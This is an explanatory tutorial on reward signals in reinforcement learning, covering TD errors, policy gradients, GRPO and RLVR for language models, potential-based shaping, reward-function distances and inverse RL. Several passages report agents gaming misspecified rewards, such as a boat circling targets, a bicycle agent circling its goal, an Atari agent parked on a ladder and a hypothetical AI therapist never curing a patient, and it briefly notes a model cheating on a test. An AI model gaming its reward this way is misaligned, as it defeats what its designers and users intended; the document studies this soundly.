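# Interpreting reward signals in reinforcement learning agents

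## What is a reward signal, and what does training do with it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a number called the reward scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and StarCraft and to control the cooling of data centres, and it is now a standard stage in training language models.

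Reward exists to drive learning, but people also treat it as evidence about the agent. One researcher looks at the rule that assigns reward and infers what the agent will do. Another sees average reward rise during training and concludes that the agent is getting better at the task. A third watches a model cheat on a test and concludes that it wants the score. Any of these conclusions might be right in a given case, but to judge them we need to know where reward enters the training process and what it does there. A very small agent is enough to show this.

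### A corridor of five cells

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a row of five cells and moves one cell left or right on each step (a step left from cell 1 leaves it where it is). Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other step earns 0. The agent's cell is the *state* and its move is the *action*. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from the policy.

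The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to cell 5 collects rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the *value* of a state as the return that the agent can expect from there. Value depends on the policy. Under the best policy, which always steps right, cells 1 to 4 have values 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Under a policy that flips a fair coin at every step, the values are about 0.27, 0.34, 0.47 and 0.71, because the agent wastes time stepping left.

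The *temporal-difference (TD) error* compares what the agent expected with what one step brought:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

Suppose the agent has the optimal values and steps left from cell 3. The reward is 0, exactly as it would have been for a step right. But the agent now stands in a cell worth 0.81 instead of one worth 1, and the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. People often gloss this quantity as surprise, and researchers have since looked for it inside brains and trained networks. Reward and surprise can come apart in both directions:

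| Step | Reward | TD error, optimal values | TD error, coin-flip values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 0 | +0.169 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −0.171 | −0.169 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 0 | +0.288 |

When only one step in a task gives a reward, the temporal-difference (TD) error at that step is zero once the agent's value estimates are accurate, because those estimates already include the reward.

The −0.171 also reflects a real loss of return. An agent that takes this one step back and then continues forward reaches cell 5 two steps late, for a return of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 instead of 0.729. The difference is 0.139, which is the size of the TD error discounted by the two steps before it (0.171 × 0.81). With γ = 1 there is no loss, because all four cells are worth 1 and the step back has a TD error of 0. Delay then doesn't lower the return, as long as the agent eventually reaches cell 5.

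In practice the algorithm has to learn the values, often by adding a fraction of each TD error to V(present state). Suppose all values start at 0, the fraction is one half, and the agent walks straight to the end twice. On the first walk the only nonzero TD error is the 1 at the last step, which raises cell 4 to 0.5. On the second walk the rewards are the same, but the step from cell 3 into cell 4 now has a TD error of 0.45, and the last step's has shrunk to 0.5.

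The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. In the corridor, each move has only one possible result, so the TD error computed with the policy's true values equals the advantage. When an action's result is random, its advantage is the average of that TD error over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

### How reward changes a policy

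Now let the policy be a network with adjustable parameters θ, and let J(θ) be its expected return. The algorithm wants the direction in which to move θ so that J rises, and it may know nothing about how the environment works. Lambert goes through the standard way around this. The probability of a rollout is a product of the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each state that results. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain θ, so the environment's terms vanish on differentiation, leaving

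∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ wₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

This is the *policy gradient*. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes that action more probable. The weight wₜ scores the outcome, and in the simplest case it is the return that followed the action. A positive weight makes the sampled action more probable, a negative weight makes it less probable, and a weight of zero has no effect. E is an average over rollouts, so the algorithm can estimate the gradient by running the policy many times and averaging the results.

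In the corridor, the network takes in a cell and outputs two probabilities. The training code then multiplies a gradient by the reward, so the formula doesn't require the policy to receive the reward as an input. The usual diagram can mislead here because it shows the reward going to the "agent", which includes the learning algorithm as well as the policy. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, uses this diagram, with an arrow carrying observation and reward from the environment to the agent. A designer can add past rewards to the policy's inputs, and a language model may come across a description of its grader in a prompt, but the update works without either. Whether some policies come to pursue reward anyway is an empirical question that the formula doesn't settle.

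Raw returns work poorly as weights because they can reinforce a bad action. For example, if a policy that almost always steps right happens to step left from cell 3, then turns around and reaches the end, the return from that left step is 0.9³ = 0.729. Because this is positive, the update makes stepping left *more* probable. Stepping right would have returned 0.9 and been reinforced more strongly, so over enough rollouts the policy still learns to step right, but a small batch can easily move it the wrong way. Subtracting a *baseline*, a number that depends on the state but not on the action, fixes this. With the value of cell 3 as the baseline, the left step is weighted by its advantage, 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171, and the update discourages it directly.

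Subtracting a baseline changes the noise in the update but not its average. If one parameter controls the probability p of stepping right from cell 3 through a logistic function, a right step has gradient 1 − p and a left step has gradient −p. Without a baseline, the average update is p(1 − p) × 0.9 − (1 − p)p × 0.729 = 0.171 × p(1 − p). With the baseline, right steps contribute nothing and left steps contribute (1 − p)(−p)(−0.171), which is also 0.171 × p(1 − p). This holds for any baseline that is the same for every action, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so a constant weight on every action cancels out on average. Lambert notes that the noise is worse when rewards are sparse, since the returns are then mostly 0s and 1s instead of clustering together.

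### Language models: RLVR and GRPO

The same method can train language models if its terms are redefined. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) define the state as the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) produced so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token. The reward usually comes once, for the whole response. According to Lambert, implementations usually set γ = 1 and treat the response as a single action. A rambling response that reaches the correct answer therefore earns the same return as a concise one, unless the designers penalise length separately.

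In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT, the score comes from a second network, the reward model, trained on people's comparisons of responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for a variant that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the learned reward model with a verification function, such as a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses the term for any training of language models against automatically checkable signals, and describes it as a leading way to improve models on mathematics and code.

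The remaining piece is the baseline. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns a value for every token with an extra network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons to avoid this: the extra network costs a lot of memory and computation, and since only the last token normally receives a score, accurate values for all the earlier tokens are hard to learn. Its replacement, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), uses other answers to the same question as the baseline:

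1. Sample a group of responses to one prompt from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. Score each response.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in that response.
5. Update the policy with these advantages as weights. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one round, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

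If two of eight responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so a reward of 0 acts as a penalty in this group. If all eight had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, and a reward of 0 would have had no effect. The same advantage applies to the whole response, so penalizing a wrong answer makes a sound first step less likely along with the mistake that followed it. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step, which lets different tokens in one response have different advantages.

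Researchers disagree about step 4. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages most in lopsided groups. A single correct response out of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while each correct response in an evenly split group gets 1. Without the division, these advantages are 0.875 and 0.5. Lambert reports that Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division because dividing favours questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. He also gives the objection that a hard question with a single correct answer in the group may be where the model has most to learn.

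RLVR is a source of reward, while GRPO is a way of turning reward into updates, so each can be used without the other. *Tulu 3* used RLVR with PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model. Combining RLVR and GRPO has since become common, and *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a growing literature of GRPO variants, some of which change the optimisation and others the way responses are sampled and reused.

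Evaluations of these models often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *PythonSaga* (2024), which presents a benchmark for code-writing models, credits the metric to Kulal and colleagues (2019) and notes that drawing just k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate. The usual estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021): draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

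pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n all fail. For the group above, with n = 8 and c = 2, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, gives 0.68, and the 2021 paper shows that the shortcut is too low on average.

With a right-or-wrong grader, pass@1 is the average reward. It is 25% both for a model that solves every problem a quarter of the time and for a model that always solves the same quarter of the problems and never the rest. With eight attempts per problem (pass@8), the first model solves about 90% of the problems at least once, while the second still solves 25%. Researchers therefore compare models' pass@k at large k to find out whether training added a skill or made an existing one more reliable.

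### Four things called "the reward"

Someone who says "the reward was wrong" could mean any of four things. In an example from Knox, a car earns +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, and on one drive it covers four stretches and then crashes. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns these numbers. A *single reward* is one of the numbers, such as the −1 for the crash. The *reward trace* is the sequence from the whole drive (+1, +1, +1, +1, −1), which totals +3. The *designer's aim* is presumably for the car to get its passengers to their destination unhurt, and it appears nowhere in the training code.

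A car that never leaves its parking space receives a total reward of 0, so the function ranks a crash above staying parked, which no designer would intend. Knox and four colleagues tested nine published reward functions for autonomous driving in the same way, comparing a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the drive that crashed the higher return.

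People infer different things from these four objects. They treat the single number as a judgment of an action, although in the corridor a good step and a bad one both receive 0, and in GRPO the effect of a 0 depends on the rest of the group. They treat the trace, usually averaged and plotted over a training run, as a sign that the agent is learning the task. A rising average means only that the policy collects more of whatever the function rewards, which with Knox's function could include longer drives before the crash.

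The boldest inferences from reward concern the designers' aim. Observers see high reward and conclude that the agent does what its designers wanted, or even that it has adopted their goal. The first conclusion requires the reward function to rank outcomes as the designers do, at least in the situations that arise. The second is about what the policy learned, so it needs evidence beyond the reward score.

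People use the reward function to infer what the agent was asked to do and, if they assume that training worked, what it will do. The first inference comes closest to a calculation, since anyone can work out the best policy for a small problem like the corridor by hand. This requires knowing not only the reward function but also how the environment responds to each action and what the discount is. With a discount of 0.9, the agent in the corridor should walk straight to cell 5, but with no discount, the same reward function makes the direct walk and the detour equally good.

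## What can be read off a reward function?

Besides working out a reward function's *optimal policies*, the ones with the highest expected return, designers and observers have to reason in the other direction. A designer starts from a task and needs a reward function whose optimal policies carry it out, while an observer starts from behaviour and wants to know which reward function produced it. Neither can count on a unique answer, because some tasks have no reward function and any task that has one has infinitely many.

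### Tasks that no reward function captures

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, stated the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal that the agent receives over time. If that were true without qualification, every goal would have a good reward function, and a designer who couldn't find one would only need to keep searching.

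In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward function. Markov reward functions are the standard kind, in which the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The paper identifies environments and tasks where they fail for each of three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible sequences of events.

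No Markov reward function can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Such a function would have to make the four acceptable policies (always left, always right, always up and always down) better than all the others. But the reward for stepping left from a given square is the same whether the agent got there by stepping left or up, so it can't depend on whether the agent has changed direction.

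To see why in a smaller case, suppose an agent passes through two states, has the same two actions in each, and must use each action exactly once. Two policies do this: action 1 then action 2, or action 2 then action 1. If a reward function makes both policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. A policy that takes action 1 twice is therefore also optimal, even though it fails the task.

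Abel and colleagues tested how often such cases arise by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward function or report that none exists. When none exists, the state may be missing information that the task depends on. On the grid, if the state also recorded the agent's last move, a reward of 1 for repeating that move would work.

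A language model's state contains the prompt and every token so far, so its reward can depend on anything in the response. But the limit still applies when the right response to one prompt depends on the responses to others. For example, a publisher might accept either British or American spelling, as long as the model uses the same one everywhere. If a grader scores each response separately and makes both policies optimal, a model that switches spelling from one prompt to the next is optimal too.

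*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) reports a more general result by Bowling and colleagues, who worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. If we understand goals as preferences over outcomes, a Markov reward function can express them if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility, and the fifth concerns timing. The completeness axiom requires every pair of outcomes to be comparable, which rules out the view that some values, such as happiness and justice, can't be measured against each other. The independence axiom rules out some common attitudes to risk. *Three Dogmas* advises researchers to know what a reward function presupposes and to stay open to other ways of stating goals, such as constraints, but it doesn't ask them to give up reward.

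A reward function can faithfully state a task only if the task is of the right kind. The function itself doesn't show whether the task is of that kind, because an optimal policy exists either way.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

If a task can be expressed as a reward function, many different reward functions will do. Multiplying every reward by any positive number, such as 10, multiplies every return by the same number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

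In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious family of harmless changes, *potential-based shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each step

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that the step leads to. Roughly, the agent receives a bonus for moving to a state of higher potential and pays it back on moving away again.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, go through the proof. Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

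[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the attempt goes on for ever and γ is below 1, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. If the attempt ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final states to zero, which has the same effect. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, and the ranking survives. (Adding a constant to every reward is a special case when attempts never end, but it can change the best policy when they do.)

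The 1999 paper also proved a converse. For any added reward that doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some original reward function for which the addition replaces every optimal policy.

This can easily happen in the corridor. Suppose a designer wants to encourage progress and adds a reward of 0.5 for every step right. Finishing from cell 4 now earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Stepping back to cell 3 and then forward to cell 4, repeated forever, earns 0.5 on every second step, for a return of 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37. The optimal policy is therefore to walk to cell 4 and then move back and forth between cells 3 and 4 without ever entering cell 5.

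A potential that rises by 0.5 per cell encourages progress without this problem. Let Φ be 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in cells 1 to 4, and 0 in cell 5, where the attempt ends:

| | Original reward | With 0.5 per step right | With potential-based shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step from 3 to 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Step from 4 to 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Step from 4 to 5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Return from cell 4, finishing | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
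| Return from cell 4, shuttling for ever | 0 | 2.37 | −1.5 |

Shaping lowers both returns by 1.5, the potential of cell 4, so the return from finishing is still higher by 1. Entering cell 5 is therefore still the best action, even though its shaped reward is −0.5 and the step from cell 3 to cell 4 has a shaped reward of 0.35. Anyone who read the shaped rewards one at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent should avoid cell 5.

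Even without the subtraction, a small enough bonus would have been harmless, but how small depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, finishing earns a higher return than shuttling as long as the bonus is below about 0.27. With γ = 0.99, the limit drops to about 0.02, because distant rewards count for more and shuttling collects more of them.

Engineers have sometimes rewarded a means to a goal as if it were the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) recall two well-known cases in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal, collecting reward without arriving. In a boat-racing game that Amodei and Clark described in 2016, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly.

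If the potential Φ is the optimal value function, the shaped reward is the TD error, which in the corridor is 0 for every step right and negative for every step left. The agent learns immediately whether a step was a mistake, which is why shaping appeals to designers when rewards are rare. But to choose this potential, the designer would already have to know the optimal values.

If the environment stays fixed, the reward can also be redistributed among an action's possible next states without changing how policies are ranked, as long as the average reward stays the same. For example, when an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both is equivalent to 2 in one and 0 in the other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) call this S′-redistribution in *STARC*. They quote a theorem that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the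 same order if and only if they differ by a combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution.

A result from 2022 shows a limit of approximate reward functions. If two reward functions rank policies differently, and neither treats all policies as equal, then there is always a pair of policies for which switching from the first to the second raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. An approximation may still work well if training never reaches such a pair, but the reward function alone can't guarantee that.

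### From the best policy to the trained one

All of this concerns optimal policies, and a trained network may not reach one. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) set up an experiment where they could check whether it did. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to identify a hidden answer. Before answering, the network could call tools that returned noisy evidence. A correct answer earned a reward discounted by the total cost of the calls. The task was small enough to compute the optimal policy exactly, by planning over every possible sequence of evidence.

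The researchers compared three ways of giving reward. *Outcome reward* scored only the final answer. A *one-step process reward* scored each tool call by how much it immediately improved the network's position, net of cost. The third was also a process reward that scored every step, but they built it from a potential and added a small perturbation that left the optimal actions unchanged. They then measured which of four candidate decision rules each trained network most resembled, using situations chosen because the rules disagree there.

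The networks trained on outcome reward or the potential-shaped reward came closest to the optimal planner. Those trained on the one-step process reward came closest to the *knowledge gradient*, a rule that chooses the call with the best expected improvement after a single step. The two rules differ, for example, when two tools settle the question together but are useless separately. The optimal planner calls both, while the knowledge gradient calls neither because the first call brings no improvement by itself.

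Wu and colleagues also varied how much later progress counted towards the reward for a call, from not at all (0) to fully (1). They had chosen the scoring so that its optimal actions matched the one-step rule at 0 and the planner at 1. Somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, the reward's optimal actions became truly optimal in most of the test situations. The trained networks switched from resembling the one-step rule to resembling the planner in the same range. This is good evidence that the calculated optimum, and not just the density of the feedback, shaped what the networks learned. Checks on the networks' internal estimates showed that networks trained on different rewards tracked the evidence about equally well but used it differently.

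The contrast between outcome and one-step reward also appeared in a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was given plain-English descriptions of the tools. It is unclear how far the contrast extends beyond that. The tasks were small and the scoring rules were hand-written, and an algorithm can be the closest of four candidates without being the one the network runs. The perturbation was designed to preserve the optimal actions, so the result doesn't cover process rewards with ordinary errors.

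### Measuring the difference between two reward functions

Comparing reward functions number by number is a poor test of whether they are equivalent, since functions that look different can be. In the table above, the potential-shaped function differs from the original on every move but has the same optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that two functions can also be almost identical numerically but rank policies in opposite orders, as happens when the same function is multiplied by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number.

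Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that removes the irrelevant differences before it compares anything. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a probability distribution over states and another over actions. Let S and S′ be states and A an action, all drawn independently.
2. Replace each reward by a standardised one: C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].
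3. Sample transitions (a state, an action and a next state) and compute the correlation ρ between the two functions' standardised rewards.
4. Report the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for exact opposites.

Step 2 removes shaping. Raising the potential of s lowers every reward for leaving s by the same amount. It lowers the average reward for leaving s by that amount too, and because the formula subtracts this average, the effect cancels. The potential of s′ cancels against the term γR(s′, A, S′) in the same way, and the last term removes constants. Step 3 removes scale, because correlation ignores it. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), a later paper on such distances, explains why researchers use a *pseudometric* here, a distance that can be 0 between two functions that aren't identical.

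In the corridor example, suppose the distributions are uniform over the five cells and two moves, and the agent stays in cell 5 once it arrives and earns nothing more. The potential-shaped function is at distance 0 from the original. Adding 0.25 for each step right gives a distance of 0.21 and leaves the walk to cell 5 optimal. Adding 0.5 gives a distance of 0.39 and makes it optimal to move back and forth forever. The distance grows smoothly with the bonus, but the optimal behaviour changes abruptly at a bonus of about 0.27.

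Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance between two reward functions gives an upper bound on *regret*, the return that an agent loses under one function by following the policy that is best for the other. The bound is proportional to the distance, so regret must approach zero as the distance does. At moderate distances the bound can be too loose to use. For the 0.5 bonus it is more than 1,000, but an agent starting in cell 1 can lose at most 0.729.

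Researchers disagree about step 2. Because it draws states independently, it includes rewards for transitions that can't happen, such as a jump from cell 1 to cell 5. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function is never trained on such transitions, so its outputs for them are unreliable. Gleave and colleagues consider it an advantage to include them, because a transition that is impossible during training may become possible once the agent is deployed. Which side is right depends on whether anyone plans to reuse the reward function in a different environment.

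Skalse and colleagues favor using the environment's real dynamics. In one version of their method, they replace each reward with the action's advantage under some fixed policy, so the method in effect compares which actions each reward function implies are better than average. They proved an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret over all pairs of policies, and showed that EPIC provides neither when regret is defined this way. In their experiments, the new distances could also track worst-case regret much more closely. However, their method requires the user to know how the environment works.

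### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover a reward function from demonstrations. Engineers use it when they can show a machine what they want but can't write it down. Gleave and colleagues call the problem inherently underconstrained, and the corridor shows why. An agent that walks straight from cell 1 to cell 5 is behaving optimally whether cell 5 gives a reward of 1 or 100. The same behavior is optimal if every step to the right adds a reward of 0.25, or if the rewards are the potential-shaped ones in the table. It is even optimal if every reward is 0, since all policies are then equally good.

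More data helps only up to a point. Even someone who knew how an agent ranked every possible policy couldn't tell apart reward functions that differ only by scaling, shaping or S′-redistribution. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly when two reward functions are equivalent for a given purpose, such as computing a certain kind of policy. An ambiguity that is harmless for one purpose can matter for another.

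The ambiguity often doesn't matter for predicting the same agent in the same environment, but it starts to matter when something changes. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the agent goes to A, and testing its behaviour reveals nothing wrong. If A becomes unreachable, the agent heads for C, the user's least preferred outcome.

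Because more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning algorithms add assumptions. Bayesian versions keep a probability distribution over all the candidate functions, while maximum-entropy versions use an extra criterion to choose one. In both cases, the result depends on these assumptions as well as on the observed behaviour.

Learning from people's choices, as in RLHF, leaves a gap of the same kind. In the standard model, a person prefers one response to another with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because only the difference between rewards matters, if all the comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, adding 5 to every score for one prompt and nothing for another fits the data equally well. So a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on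 another is not evidence that the first response was better. GRPO avoids this particular problem because it subtracts the group's mean, which removes any offset shared by all responses to a prompt.

### Means written in as ends

Behaviour can also be ambiguous about motive, which does more harm. Marklund and colleagues describe Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly concludes she likes them will cook more vegetables, when a healthier ice cream would have pleased her more.

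In reinforcement learning terms, the assistant has confused reward with value. Health is the reward, and vegetables have value because they lead to it. Marklund and colleagues argue that the usual way of learning rewards from comparisons systematically produces this confusion. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to consider where each clip is heading, but the algorithm treats their choices as judgments only of what happens within the clips. The researchers proved that in the extreme case, where people compare single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the optimal value function plus a constant.

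Shaping with the value function is safe because it uses differences in value, so an agent is penalized for leaving a valuable state. Rewarding the value itself removes that penalty. Suppose the reward for entering a cell in the corridor is 90% the true reward and 10% the cell's optimal value. Finishing from cell 4 then earns 0.9, but shuttling between cells 3 and 4 earns 0.947, so the optimal agent never finishes.

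Marklund and colleagues built a three-state example in which an error in the learned reward function leads the agent to earn the lowest possible true reward. The agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an instrumental state with reward −1, and reaches a terminal goal with a large reward M. It then returns to the common state, where it usually waits for a long time. Let M be 1,000 and a round trip take 100 steps on average, so that repeating the trip earns about 10 per step. Suppose the learned function wrongly assigns 50 to the instrumental state. By that function, an agent that stays there forever collects 50 per step, compared with about 10.5 for repeating the trip, but its true reward is −1 per step. They prove that however slight the mixing of value into reward, this outcome follows if M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

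According to the paper, an environment is prone to this when states with high reward are hard to revisit and states with low reward but high value are easy to revisit. The game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions, since completing the level ends the game and the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it using a reward function learned from human feedback, and the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed, which suggests that people had been rewarding progress.

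Marklund and colleagues admit that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings, and their theorem covers only the three-state example. Their example of an AI therapist that keeps a patient practising short exercises and never moves on to a cure is hypothetical. Still, someone reading a reward function can use their argument to look for an intermediate achievement that earns reward on every visit and can be undone without penalty.

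### Looking inside a learned reward function

A hand-written reward function is a few lines of code that anyone can read, but a learned one is a neural network, and its designers may not know what it responds to. They could train a policy on it and observe how the policy behaves, but this takes a lot of compute, and if the policy does badly, they can't tell whether the problem is in the reward or the training.

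Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined the networks directly. In one experiment, an agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each step. They trained it on the true rewards, which should be much easier than learning from people's choices. Then they drew *saliency maps*, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's output.

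The maps showed that the network wasn't using the first image, so it couldn't have been checking whether the agent had moved onto the goal's position. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 1 when no goal was visible and 0 otherwise, a shortcut that works because the agent covers the goal on arrival. They tested the guess with images that would never occur in the game. With the goal deleted, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent hadn't reached a goal. With a second goal added, it gave close to 0 for reaching the first. With many goals, it gave a negative reward.

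The reward function trained good policies despite seeming broken, even on a new grid with goals in both corners. Its outputs there were wrong, near 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, but reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else. The paper also notes that the reward function would fail completely if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would head straight for that object.

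Researchers found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest. The reward network relied mainly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, and the network relied on the ball instead. When the researchers hid the score in Seaquest, the network's output became much noisier, but a policy trained on that output still averaged 540 points, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward.

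Saliency maps are good at finding what a reward network depends on but bad at showing whether that dependence matters to the optimal policy. Michaud and colleagues explain that the maps treat every change in output as equally important, but multiplying all rewards by a large number has no effect on that policy, while a small change that swaps the best and second-best states has a large effect.

Shaping doesn't affect the optimal policy, so Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, used an algorithm to search all the shaped versions of a reward function for the one that is easiest to read, then plotted it. They measured readability in two ways, by how close most rewards are to zero and by how smoothly rewards vary from one step to the next. On a 10 × 10 grid, they took a simple reward for reaching one square and disguised it with various potentials,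 including a random one. The plots of the disguised versions were hard to interpret, but after the search, the single rewarding square was visible again.

Reward functions learned from data were harder to interpret. Those learned from comparisons on the grid still looked very noisy after simplification, and those learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. What remained was probably error, because if such a function had been the true reward in a different form, the search should have been able to simplify it. In a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, simplification helped more, particularly when the simulated people had been rewarding progress, but some noise was left.

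Jenner and Gleave add a warning that applies to every use of equivalence. Two reward functions can share their optimal policies and still differ in how easily a learning algorithm finds those policies, so a policy trained on the original function may not behave as the simplified plot suggests. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) treats *invariance* (keeping the same optimal policies), *interpretability* and *informativeness* (how much a reward helps the agent learn) as separate properties. In the corridor, the last two conflict. A single 1 at cell 5 is the easiest version to read, but an untrained agent has to reach cell 5 by chance before it learns anything. The version shaped with the optimal values penalises every wrong step immediately, but its reward for reaching the goal is 0.

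## When does a negative reward change behaviour?

Reading a reward's sign as approval or disapproval can be misleading. In the potential-shaped corridor, entering cell 5 gave −0.5 but was still the best move. A learning algorithm uses the TD error or the advantage, which compare a reward with an expectation, so a reward of −1 can reinforce an action if the usual result is −2. The effect of a negative reward on behaviour depends on the other rewards available and on whether the agent can end the episode.

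### Adding the same number to every reward

Suppose an agent's task never ends, and a designer adds c to every reward. From any state and under any policy, the return changes by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

Since every return changes by the same amount, the ranking of policies does not change. In an endless version of the corridor, an agent that enters cell 5 earns 1 and goes straight back to cell 1. With γ = 0.9, always stepping right has a return of 2.12 from cell 1. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the agent receives −1, −1, −1, 0 repeatedly, for a return of −7.88. Always stepping right is still the best policy, even though the agent no longer receives any positive rewards. The shift also does not change the ranking if every attempt lasts exactly T steps, because without discounting it adds Tc to every return.

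Adding a constant c to the reward at every step can change the agent's behaviour when its choices affect how long an attempt lasts. A policy that finishes in 4 steps receives c four times, and one that finishes in 40 steps receives it forty times. The shift therefore favours shorter attempts if c is negative and longer ones if c is positive.

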